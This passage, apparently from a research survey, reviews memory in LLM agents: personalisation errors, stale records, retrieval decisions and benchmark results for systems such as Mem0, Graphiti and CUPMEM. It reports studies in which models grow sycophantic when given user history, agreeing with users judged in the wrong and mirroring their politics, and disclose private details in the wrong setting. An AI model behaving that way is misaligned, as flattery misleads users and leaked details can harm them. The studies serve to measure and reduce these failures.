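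With Qwen3-8B and three of the memory systems, about 61% of errors on the benchmark occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant record. Better search won't fix errors caused by how the model uses a record it has found. In the LoCoMo error analysis by Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, most errors came from missing evidence.

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied factual errors that appear only when a model has access to the user's history. They also tested how such a model might affect someone who learns from it, using small language models as the learners. Larger models taught these learners the answers to questions they had got wrong. Learners with a personalised teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average than those with an ordinary teacher. Each comparison used 100 questions from a benchmark built to study this kind of error, so the effect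 may be smaller in ordinary lessons.

In two of these studies, researchers wrote or selected histories to expose a weakness. That is a sensible way to test whether memory can lower accuracy, but estimating how much it does in practice requires histories from real people.

### Two weeks of history from 38 people

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected chat histories from 38 American students. For two weeks, the students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and examined two kinds of sycophancy.

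The first was excessive agreement. The models gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of human annotators in 81.5% of sampled cases.

| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversation |
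|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points, so the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 30% to roughly 75%. A memory profile summarised what the conversations revealed about the user. For the first three models, it had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have had more influence than the information about the user. Testing the profile without the instruction would help to separate the two effects.

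Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable when its prompt contained synthetic conversations on general topics unrelated to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 9 points and GPT-4.1 Mini by 5. Some of the increase therefore comes from having a long conversation in the prompt, whoever took part in it. The figure for Llama is less certain because the model produced nonsense with 55% of the synthetic conversations, and Jain and colleagues excluded those.

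The second kind of sycophancy was mirroring the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own politics on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which explanations drew on their history. On average, having the history made no significant difference to the ratings. They rose only where the model could infer the student's politics. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model's guess was very accurate than when it made no guess.

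This second result is only a correlation. The students rated both the accuracy of the model's guess and the explanations, and the regression did not adjust for how generously each student rated in general, so students who gave high marks to everything could account for part of the increase.

Researchers have studied emotional advice less than factual accuracy. The ten conflicts cover some emotional advice, since people often ask about a quarrel when they are upset. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) examines how user memory changes a model's emotional reasoning.

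### Lasting effects and simulated users

None of these experiments shows that an agreeable assistant changes its user. A judge model graded the personal advice, and the students rated the political explanations once, at the end. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions, mood or behaviour changed. They expect mirroring to grow stronger over longer periods but did not test this. To measure lasting effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to assistants with or without memory and follow their beliefs and decisions for months.

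Simulated users are a cheaper alternative. A program gives a language model a person's stored history and prompts it to respond as that person would. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) represents each person by a few past posts and a persona, a description of stable traits that another model writes from the same posts. The posts must not include the conversation the simulator has to continue, because the simulator could then copy the answer.

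A user's viewing history can help a model predict what they will watch next. In *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems*, Wanyan, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rank ten films, one of which the person had watched next. Given a profile of the person's long-term tastes, the model ranked the right film in the top three in 36% of cases. Adding recent interests raised this to 40%, and the complete system, which also looks for patterns in the order of viewing, reached 48%. Chance would give 30%, but their random baseline scored only 24%, which suggests a small sample. Longer viewing histories tended to lower accuracy, perhaps because they drew the model's attention away from recent viewing.

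Simulators are much less convincing in conversation. The grading instructions in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) penalise typical mistakes, such as writing polished messages for a user who writes tersely, combining several follow-up questions into one message, and offering to help as if the user were the assistant.

Timing is also a problem. Tang and colleagues measured how unevenly people spaced their requests for help, using a score that runs from −1 to 1:

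B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. The score was 0.79 for real users, who made many requests close together and then none for a long time. It was only 0.17 when a language model was given the same moments and chose when to ask. A simulated user can help a developer find faults in an assistant, but these differences make it a poor guide to how a real person would change over months of use.

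### Personal details in the wrong setting

When an agent writes to other people on the user's behalf, an unnecessary personal detail can harm the user as well as annoy them. Suppose the user in the running example asks for an email to her landlord about a broken boiler. If the agent mentions that her contract may not be renewed, the landlord learns something that could harm her.

Researchers usually analyse such cases with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), the theory describes each flow of information by the type of information, its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns and the terms on which it is shared. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. The user told the assistant about her contract while talking about her worries, but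 the same fact may be appropriate in a letter to an employment lawyer, so labelling the record "private" or "public" isn't enough.

The benchmark CIMemories tests whether a model shares a user's information inappropriately. It gives the model the user's records and a task, such as applying for a bank loan, and each record is labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for that task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for frontier models on this benchmark. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used it to show that harmless-looking extra training can make inappropriate sharing worse. For example, a model trained to be more helpful may disclose details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

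*HEAMS* (2026) scores agents in its disclosure test on what they leak, how helpful they are, and how much of the permitted information they include. It uses all three measures because an agent that shared nothing would avoid every violation but couldn't complete a loan application.

### What each remedy costs

Most remedies reduce over-personalisation or sycophancy partly by making the agent use its records less. The table shows results from three studies. The PersistBench figures are averages over several models, the MemSyco-Bench figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the OP-Bench figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

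| Remedy | Benchmark | Benefit | Cost to useful personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include only records with a similarity above 0.6 | PersistBench | Leakage fell from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failure to use helpful records rose from 20% to 97% |
| Let a second model select the records | PersistBench | Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, sycophancy hardly changed | Failure to use helpful records rose from 19% to 27% |
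| Tell the model to use memory only when appropriate | MemSyco-Bench | With the full conversation, accuracy rose by 31.6 points when memory conflicted with evidence | Accuracy on personal requests fell by 13 to 21 points |
| Remind the model to check relevance, show it worked examples, or condense the records with several agents | OP-Bench | Scores rose by up to 20% | Recall on LoCoMo fell by up to 8.5% |
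| Have the model criticise its choice of records, or condense them with ComoRAG | OP-Bench | Scores rose by up to 6.7% | Recall stayed about the same |

The similarity threshold worked by blocking nearly all stored records, since even helpful ones are rarely that similar to the request. The second model was a better compromise for leakage but did little against sycophancy, possibly because a user's opinion about a subject is relevant to a question about it.

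In tests by Xiang and colleagues, asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points and accuracy on personal requests by 22 to 46 points. The question doesn't mention memory, so it gives the model no reason to reconsider how it used a stored record.

More specific instructions can improve the trade-off between avoiding failures and using helpful records. Pulipaka and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the memory instructions, using examples of failures and the judge's comments. The resulting prompt tells the model to sort records into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat the user's opinions as facts. None of the other prompts they tried was better at both. But the program learned from 60 of the benchmark's own samples, so the prompt may work less well on other requests.

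In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) have the model reason about what the user means before it decides which preferences to apply. Their method resolved 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a large commercial assistant. A test on bad cases alone can't show how often the method discards a preference that would have helped.

Sun and colleagues intervene inside the model instead of changing the prompt. Let h be the model's internal state at one layer without the user's history, and h′ the state with it. The difference v = h′ − h is the shift that the history causes. A small classifier reads h′ and estimates the probability p that the history is distorting a factual answer. In the simplest version, the program corrects the state whenever p reaches a threshold τ:

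h̃ = h′ − v if p ≥ τ, and h̃ = h′ otherwise

Subtracting v restores the state the model would have had at that layer without any history. If the classifier misjudges a personal request, the user therefore loses the personalisation. Two other versions make gradual adjustments when the estimated risk is low, and can also strengthen the history's influence. Sun and colleagues report that their method raised the average of the factual and personal scores by more than 50%, while performance on personal questions was maintained. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so developers who can only send text to a commercial model can't use it.

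## Outdated memories

A stale record was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is. If the January record in the running example reads "The user is vegan", it became stale on 1 May, when she began eating fish again.

### Stale, false and historical records

An outdated record needs different treatment from one that was never true or one that is irrelevant to the current request. For example, a record of what a user was eating in March may be out of date when she asks for restaurant suggestions in June, but the agent still needs it if she later asks what she was eating in March.

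| Record | Request | Status | Right treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user is vegan." | A restaurant for herself | Stale | Use the newer record about fish |
| "Ana is allergic to peanuts." | A restaurant for dinner with Ana | False, since the allergy was always to walnuts | Correct it |
| "The assistant fixed a date parser." | A restaurant for herself | Irrelevant | Leave it out of this answer |
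| "The user is vegan." | What she was eating in March | True for the period in question | Use it |

Unlike a false record, a stale record is still correct for dates before the fact changed. If the program deleted it, the agent could no longer answer a question about an earlier date, such as the one about March. Whether a fact has been replaced, unlike whether it is relevant, doesn't depend on the request, so the system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) stores a link from each replaced fact to its replacement for later searches to use.

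Two records can also differ without either being outdated. *MemConflict* (2026) distinguishes facts that change over time from preferences that depend on circumstances. If a user eats fish in restaurants but not at home, records of both habits are current.

Outdated records are hard to catch because they pass the usual checks. A record can be relevant to the task, correctly retrieved and faithful to its source, and still be unsafe to act on (Xiong, Zhang et al., *TRACE*, 2026).

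### Why similarity search misses the change

Suppose the store contains "The user works at a design studio" from January and "The user works at a publishing house" from August. The question "Where do I work now?" mentions neither employer, so it matches both records about equally well. The word "now" doesn't help, because both records are in the present tense. The embedding usually represents only a record's text, not its date, so small differences in wording decide which employer ranks first.

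In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often search returns an outdated version of a fact. The test used 468 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a politician's office. A program wrote a short sentence for each version of each fact, 995 in all, and then asked for the current value. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions and the current version first for 46%. It almost never ranked a different fact first. BM25 ranked an outdated version first for 59% of the questions.

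One fix is to take the two most similar sentences and put the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46% to 93%. For the 45 facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53%, because the newest version was often not among the two sentences. Adding a recency term to the similarity score, as many systems do, gave a share of 78% over all facts.

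### Correct first results, wrong answers

A better first result did not always lead to a better answer. Murshed gave the top five sentences from each method to two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, and asked them the same questions. The table also shows contamination, the share of questions where the top five sentences included both a current and an outdated version of the fact. All figures are percentages.

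| Method | Current version first | Contamination | Qwen2.5 correct, no dates | GLM-4.6 correct, no dates | Qwen2.5 correct, dates shown | GLM-4.6 correct, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Similarity search, sorted by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Name matching, all versions kept | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
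| Name matching, newest version kept | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Sorting by date doubled the share of first results that were correct but lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 56% to 33%. Sorting only reordered the sentences, so the old versions were still in the prompt.

The last two rows are a controlled comparison. Both methods recognise the name in the question, look up the sentences about that person or organisation, and put the newest first. They returned the same first sentence for all 468 questions, so a developer who checked only the first result would have rated them as equal. The only difference is that one store still contained the old versions, which filled places two to five, while the other had overwritten them. Qwen2.5 answered 33% of questions correctly with the old versions present and 98% without them.

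Qwen2.5 tended to give the value that appeared last in the prompt. It was right 99% of the time when given only the current sentence. Adding one outdated sentence lowered its accuracy to 85% if that sentence came before the current one, and to 31% if it came after. Prompts usually list results from best to worst, so sorting by date moved the current version further from the question and left an old one nearer. When Murshed reversed the list, accuracy with date sorting rose from 33% to 70%. GLM-4.6 was much less sensitive to the order, but one outdated sentence still lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points.

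Showing the year beside each sentence almost removed the problem. Qwen2.5 then scored 98.3% with or without the old versions, and GLM-4.6's gap between the two conditions shrank from 29.5 points to 1.5.

An outdated record also harms accuracy more than an unrelated one of the same length. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four short statements, one of which contained the current answer. When the other three were unrelated to the question, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version lowered their accuracy to 44.6% and 87.8%, and every new wrong answer was the outdated value. In Huang's test, by comparison, nine unrelated facts lowered the model's score by only one point.

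The statements in this test were numbered, and the prompt explained that higher numbers replaced lower ones. This numbering protected Qwen2.5-7B from outdated answers far less than years protected the larger models in *StaleBench*. The model's smaller size may be one reason. Another is that many of the old values were true in the real world and the new ones were invented. One "update", for example, changed the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd, so the model's training probably favoured the outdated answer. Models seldom learn a private user's diet or employer in training, so this second effect should be weaker for user history.

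### Recognising that two records describe the same fact

A program can replace an old record only if it detects that the new one describes the same fact. This was easy in the comparison above because every sentence contained the full name. Murshed also tested a harder version, in which later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows the percentage of times the current version came first in this harder test.

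| How the program recognised the same fact | Full names | Short forms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| A language model's judgement (GLM-4.6) | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Approximate spelling | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Approximate spelling, also applied to the question | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| Perfect recognition when storing | 97.9 | 82.7 |

The language model's input usually included the right candidate, but the model did not merge the two records. Unlike the programs that matched names or spellings, it had no list of names, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are worse at this task in general.

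Applying the same matching to the question raised the score by almost 12 points and required no extra resources. The result was slightly better than with perfect recognition at storage, because perfect recognition was still paired with similarity search to find the answer, which sometimes missed a record with a short name. However, the name list contained exactly the people and organisations in the questions. With a longer list of 2,995 names, the method scored about 20 points below perfect recognition.

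Name matching would also help a personal assistant less. The 468 facts concern 467 different people and organisations, so recognising the name was nearly the same as recognising the fact. In a user's history, most records are about the same person, so her name doesn't show which of them a new message affects. The assistant has to recognise that "I had mackerel last night" bears on her diet and not on her commute.

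### How Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem failed

Murshed tested three memory products and a reconstruction of ERASE on 150 of the facts. ERASE is a research method that edits stored facts whenever a related one arrives. Qwen2.5-14B answered from the five results each system returned, which were shown without dates.

| System | Model managing the store | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search, everything kept | None | 57.3% |
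| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | Qwen2.5-14B | 62.7% |
| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | Qwen2.5-14B | 72.0% |
| Graphiti, as installed | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid links first | Qwen2.5-14B | 89.3% |
| LangMem | Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3% |
| LangMem | GLM-4.6 | 61.3% |
| ERASE | Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7% |
| ERASE | GLM-4.6 | 98.0% |
| Name matching, newest version kept | None | 100.0% |

The Mem0 result depended on the version. Version 0.1.118 follows the procedure described earlier and did update memories, but for 84 of the 150 questions it returned a memory marked as updated whose text still gave an old value. Version 2.0.11 stores new text only by adding records, and it turned 329 sentences into 857 memories without updating any.

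Graphiti detected most of the changes, marking 157 links as invalid where the data contained 179 replacements. Its default search did not use these marks and returned invalid links alongside valid ones. Ranking the valid links first raised accuracy by 30 points without changing the store.

LangMem did worse with the larger model. GLM-4.6 rewrote single facts as career histories, often adding information from its own training. One memory listed a motorcycle racer's teams up to 2021, although the data ended in 2020. Such a history may be accurate, but it no longer clearly answers the question, and the answering model often gave neither the current value nor an old one.

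ERASE came closest to name matching, but with Qwen2.5-14B it also deleted facts about people the new sentence didn't mention. For 13% of the facts, none of the results contained any version of the fact. These comparisons used few facts and only one answering model, so they are better evidence of how each product can fail than of which is best. They also show that developers should test the installed version with its default search, since the documentation may describe a step that no longer runs or that the search ignores.

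### Changes that nobody states

*StaleBench* states every change explicitly, but in conversation people often mention an event and leave its consequences unsaid. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 such cases, each placed in a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. In one, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but a good assistant should stop assuming that the user cycles.

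In half of the cases, both messages concern the same attribute, as when someone who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. Each case has three tests:

- **State resolution** asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
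- **Premise resistance** makes a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The model should point out the problem.
- **Implicit policy adaptation** makes an ordinary request that mentions neither message, such as how to get to work this week. The model should take the injury into account unprompted.

The table gives the percentage of tests passed. In each pair, the first figure is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes that affect a related one. LightMem, Mem0 and CUPMEM (Chao and colleagues' own system) all used GPT-4o-mini as the base model.

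| System | Overall | Direct question | Old fact assumed | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3 | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 |
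| CUPMEM | 68.0 | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing systems. It recognised 92% of changes to the same attribute when asked about them directly, but resisted only 30% of requests that assumed the old fact. It must therefore have been able to identify most of the changes it failed to mention. The other models almost never challenged the outdated assumption.

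When LightMem received a new message, the old evidence was among the three most similar records in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those old records needed an update. Both versions stayed in the store. Requests that assume the old fact resemble the old record, which ranked first for 84.5% of them. LightMem failed 99% of these tests even when it retrieved the new evidence. For ordinary requests, the old record ranked first only about a quarter of the time, but LightMem still failed 79% of the tests in which it retrieved the new evidence.

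Some cases require a bold inference. In one, the user has got used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The intended conclusion is that the user has moved, but the user could also be on holiday. The scoring partly allows for this, since an answer to the direct question passes if it treats the old fact as possibly out of date. For ordinary requests, the judge model rejected about one in six answers that human markers accepted, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher.

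### Revising old records when new ones arrive

CUPMEM tries to find the consequences of a change when it stores the new message, before anyone asks a question that depends on them. It keeps current facts about the user under fixed headings, such as health, work and transport. In the cycling case, it works in four steps:

1. It extracts the broken leg as a change under health.
2. It predicts which other headings the change could affect, here including transport, and collects the old records under them. It also adds a few similar records from the rest of the store, in case the prediction missed something.
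3. A language model decides whether to keep each old record, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. The cycling record becomes stale. Nobody has said how the user now gets to work, so the current commute is unknown.
4. When a request arrives, CUPMEM identifies what it assumes and checks this against the marks. It then answers from current records and treats stale ones only as history.

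With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The largest gains were on requests that assumed the old fact, which step 4 checks for explicitly. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. If the requests that assume the old fact were excluded, Gemini would lead overall, with about 72% to CUPMEM's 64%. Marking the cycling record as stale prevents a bad answer about bicycles but doesn't produce a good plan for getting to work.

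The weakness on ordinary requests may come partly from the base model. Xiong and colleagues later ran CUPMEM with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 of the cases in which one attribute affects another. It passed 75% of the tests with ordinary requests and 80.6% of all tests. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they turned each case into a team task in which one agent leaves, four others change the shared plans, and the first agent returns.

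The same study gives scores for other base models on these cases. Before the agent can use an old record, TRACE, the study's own system, checks it against what changed while the agent was away.

| Base model | Best simpler method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

The model mattered more than the method here, since Gemini 3 Flash with a simpler method beat both other models when they used TRACE. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may handle unstated changes better.

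In the team version, CUPMEM used about two million tokens per case, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as the simpler methods. Its fixed headings limit which changes it can track. Each *STALE* case contains only one change, whereas a real user may break a leg, recover and then move house.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, follow recorded links to find the consequences of a change instead of predicting them. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions based on the old address may also be out of date. The system marks that address as superseded and follows the links to everything that depended on it. Claims based on the address then need checking, and decisions based on those claims are kept only as history. The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion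 and withdrew the conclusion when a reason no longer held.

Following the links reduced wrong answers from 11 to 3 out of 300, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the links, whereas an agent would have to record them as it worked or infer them from old text. The study didn't test whether an agent could do either.

### Four remedies and where each fails

**Overwriting** works well when users state each change plainly and in order. On a test of this kind, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% correct answers when each new value replaced the old one and 58.3% when the store kept both. But a program that has overwritten the January record can't report what the user was eating in March or undo a mistake. If it kept a single entry for her health, a passing cold could replace a permanent allergy. Merging records too readily also destroys detail. An early version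 of the system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) merged near-duplicates and scored only 0.13 out of 1 for recalling dialogue, so its developers switched to keeping distinct facts and replacing only contradictory ones.

Overwriting can also fail when old information arrives late. Suppose that in June the user uploads an email she wrote in February, calling herself vegan. A program that treats the latest arrival as current will overwrite the newer record about fish. Murshed tested this by scrambling either the dates or the order of arrival. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the current version still came first.

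| Method | Dates and order correct | Dates scrambled | Order of arrival scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the top two results by date | 92.5 | 48.4 | 92.5 |
| Overwrite with the latest arrival | 97.2 | 97.2 | 47.2 |
| Mark the earlier arrival as invalid | 97.2 | 97.2 | 47.2 |
| Overwrite only if the new record has a later date | 97.2 | 48.8 | 97.2 |

Each method relies on either the dates of the records or the order in which they arrived, and fails when that information is wrong. A mistaken overwrite is especially hard to notice because the model is left with only the outdated record and nothing that contradicts it.

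**Marking a record as invalid** keeps it available for questions about the past and makes mistakes reversible. In *StaleBench*, marking was as accurate as overwriting when the program recognised names well, though it stored about twice as many records. With the weaker embedding threshold, marking was slightly less accurate (82.1%, against 85.9% for overwriting) because the program wrongly marked a correct record, which then ranked below its supposed replacement. Marking fails completely if the search ignores the marks, as Graphiti's did.

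**Showing dates** is the simplest remedy, and it relies on the base model to choose between old and new records. It needs accurate dates, which some products don't provide. For example, neither Mem0 version returned the date from which a fact was valid. It also works only if the newest record is retrieved. Even then, the model may miss a consequence that nobody stated. The models in *STALE* read the sessions in chronological order and still failed most of the tests.

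The way a prompt presents a fact's history also affects accuracy. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) found that listing separate dated versions of a fact led to 72 correct answers out of 81, while a single passage that included the fact's history led to 79. Spencer attributes the difference to old values appearing as separate entries in the prompt. A developer might therefore write "She has eaten fish since May 2026 and was vegan before that" instead of listing two dated records.

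**Asking the user** is the best choice when records conflict and none clearly replaces the others. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 such cases, including preferences that depend on the situation, habits that people repeatedly drop and resume, and sources that contradict each other. For example, if someone keeps giving up running and starting again, the newest record doesn't establish whether they are running this week.

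An agent that asked about every difference between records would annoy users. *SubtleMemory* (2026) instructs the model to ask for clarification only when records support incompatible answers to the current question, and to answer directly when the records can all be true. Asking fails when the agent doesn't notice the conflict, as usually happened in *STALE*, or when the user isn't there to reply. If the user is absent, the agent can sometimes choose an option that suits both records, such as a restaurant that serves fish and vegan dishes.

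## Deciding when to retrieve and what to forget

A program that manages an agent's history must decide whether to search the store for the current request, whether to show the base model what the search returned, and whether to keep a record. Skipping a search or withholding a record can worsen only the current answer, because the record is still there for the next request. Deleting a record affects every later request that needs it.

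### When a search is worthwhile

Retrieval is worthwhile when the expected gain from a useful record exceeds the expected loss from a misleading one plus the cost:

p₊G > p₋L + c

Here p₊ is the probability that retrieval puts a useful record in the prompt, and G is how much that record improves the answer. p₋ is the probability that it puts a misleading record there, and L is the harm that record does. The term c accounts for the search, the extra tokens and the delay, converted into the same units as G and L.

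The table applies this condition to two requests from the running example. The numbers are invented, and answer quality runs from 0 to 100 points.

| Request | p₊ | G | p₋ | L | c | Expected gain | Expected loss plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to cook for a friend | 0.80 | 40 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 32 | 2 |
| Why the sky is blue | 0.01 | 5 | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |

The program should retrieve for the first request and not for the second, and even rough estimates would give the same result. The decision is harder when p₊ is small and G is very large. When a user with a nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, nothing in the request suggests that her history matters. But if a dangerous recipe counts as a loss of 1,000 points, a 1% chance of finding the allergy record is worth 10 points, which outweighs the 4 points against retrieving. A program that skips the search whenever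 a request looks impersonal will miss such cases.

L can be large too, especially when the agent can act. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether everyday traits in a user's records, such as impatience, changed the settings an agent chose when using tools for unrelated tasks. The average failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it.

Retrieving for every request can be worse than having no memory. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several memory systems on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 13.0% correctly without memory, 12.0% with Mem0 and 10.4% with MemRL, though A-Mem raised the score to 15.1%. Self-RAG, which lets the model decide whether to retrieve, avoided most of the harm but produced no clear benefit, averaging almost the same as no memory across five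 benchmarks.

Most of the potential harm arises only when the program puts records in the prompt. An ordinary embedding search takes little compute, so the program can often search first and use the results to decide which records to include. Skipping the search saves more compute when a model directs the search, as in AutoMEM.

### Searching when nobody asks

Suppose the user says that Ana is coming to dinner on Friday. The user hasn't asked a question, but a helpful assistant would look up Ana and mention her walnut allergy. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction can produce this behaviour. Their system, MemCog, stores information about a user as linked pages that the model can browse. Its prompt tells the model to check these pages whenever the user mentions a person, place or topic that may connect to something stored, or says something that may contradict it.

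The table shows the effect of removing this instruction or the links between pages. The second benchmark has 500 short remarks, each with three stored facts that the assistant should recall.

| Version | Correct answers on LoCoMo | Recall after remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MemCog | 89.8% | 59.5% |
| No instruction to search unasked | 89.5% | 44.9% |
| No links between pages | 83.0% | 55.3% |

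Removing the instruction lowered question-answering scores by only 0.35 points but lowered recall after remarks by 14.6 points. This makes sense because a question about the past already prompts the model to search. A developer who tested only on questions would see almost no benefit from the instruction.

The instruction may matter more than the rest of the system. The same base model reached 56.5% recall with the full history in its prompt and a similar instruction, only three points below MemCog. But human judges rated MemCog's precision higher (91% versus 73%), so the pages may help the model avoid bringing up the wrong things.

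Every remark in this benchmark calls for stored facts, so it can't measure how often MemCog interrupts when it should say nothing. MemCog's prompt tells the model to consider whether a fact is relevant, timely and appropriate before mentioning it, but the models tested in OP-Bench often failed at this kind of judgement.

### Reminders during a task

In a long task, an agent may read a rule early on and break it 20 steps later, even though the rule is still in its context window. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a remedy in which a second model, the memory agent, monitors the working agent and keeps a bank of notes. The bank contains facts and requirements, past attempts with their outcomes, and a private summary of progress and open goals.

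At every step, the memory agent reads the latest eight messages and updates the bank. It then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next call or stays silent. Its instructions are to speak up only when the working agent is about to neglect something that matters for the next action. In one test, a customer claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the records showed that he or she was an ordinary member. Without the memory agent, the working agent paid compensation based on the claim. When the memory agent was present, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified record.

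The researchers compared this design with simpler ones on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served the customers, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent. The table shows the percentage of conversations that succeeded.

| Version | Airline (50) | Retail (114) | Telecoms (114) | Average of the three | All 278 conversations |
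|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 55.0 |
| Bank, selective reminders | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 64.3 | 61.2 |
| Bank, reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 61.5 |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 58.6 |
| Reminders without a bank | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| Mem0 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that selective reminders had the best average across the three domains. That average gives each airline conversation more than twice the weight of any other. In total, selective reminders succeeded in 170 conversations, constant reminders in 171, and both Mem0 and reminders without a bank in 169. The paper's main results list 172 for selective reminders, so differences of one or two conversations are not meaningful. Showing the whole bank succeeded in 163, which suggests that choosing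 what to show helps, but a gap of seven conversations could also be due to chance.

The result for reminders without a bank also makes it unclear how much of the gain came from memory. Opus 4.6 is a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, and its advice may have helped with or without stored notes. When Opus 4.6 also did the tasks, the memory agent raised success by only 2.5 points on τ²-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 85 command-line tasks, the gain was 8.3 points for Sonnet (seven tasks) and 2.4 points for Opus (two tasks). The design also adds calls to a frontier model at every step, and a developer could use that budget to run the stronger model on the tasks instead.

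### Checking the records before answering

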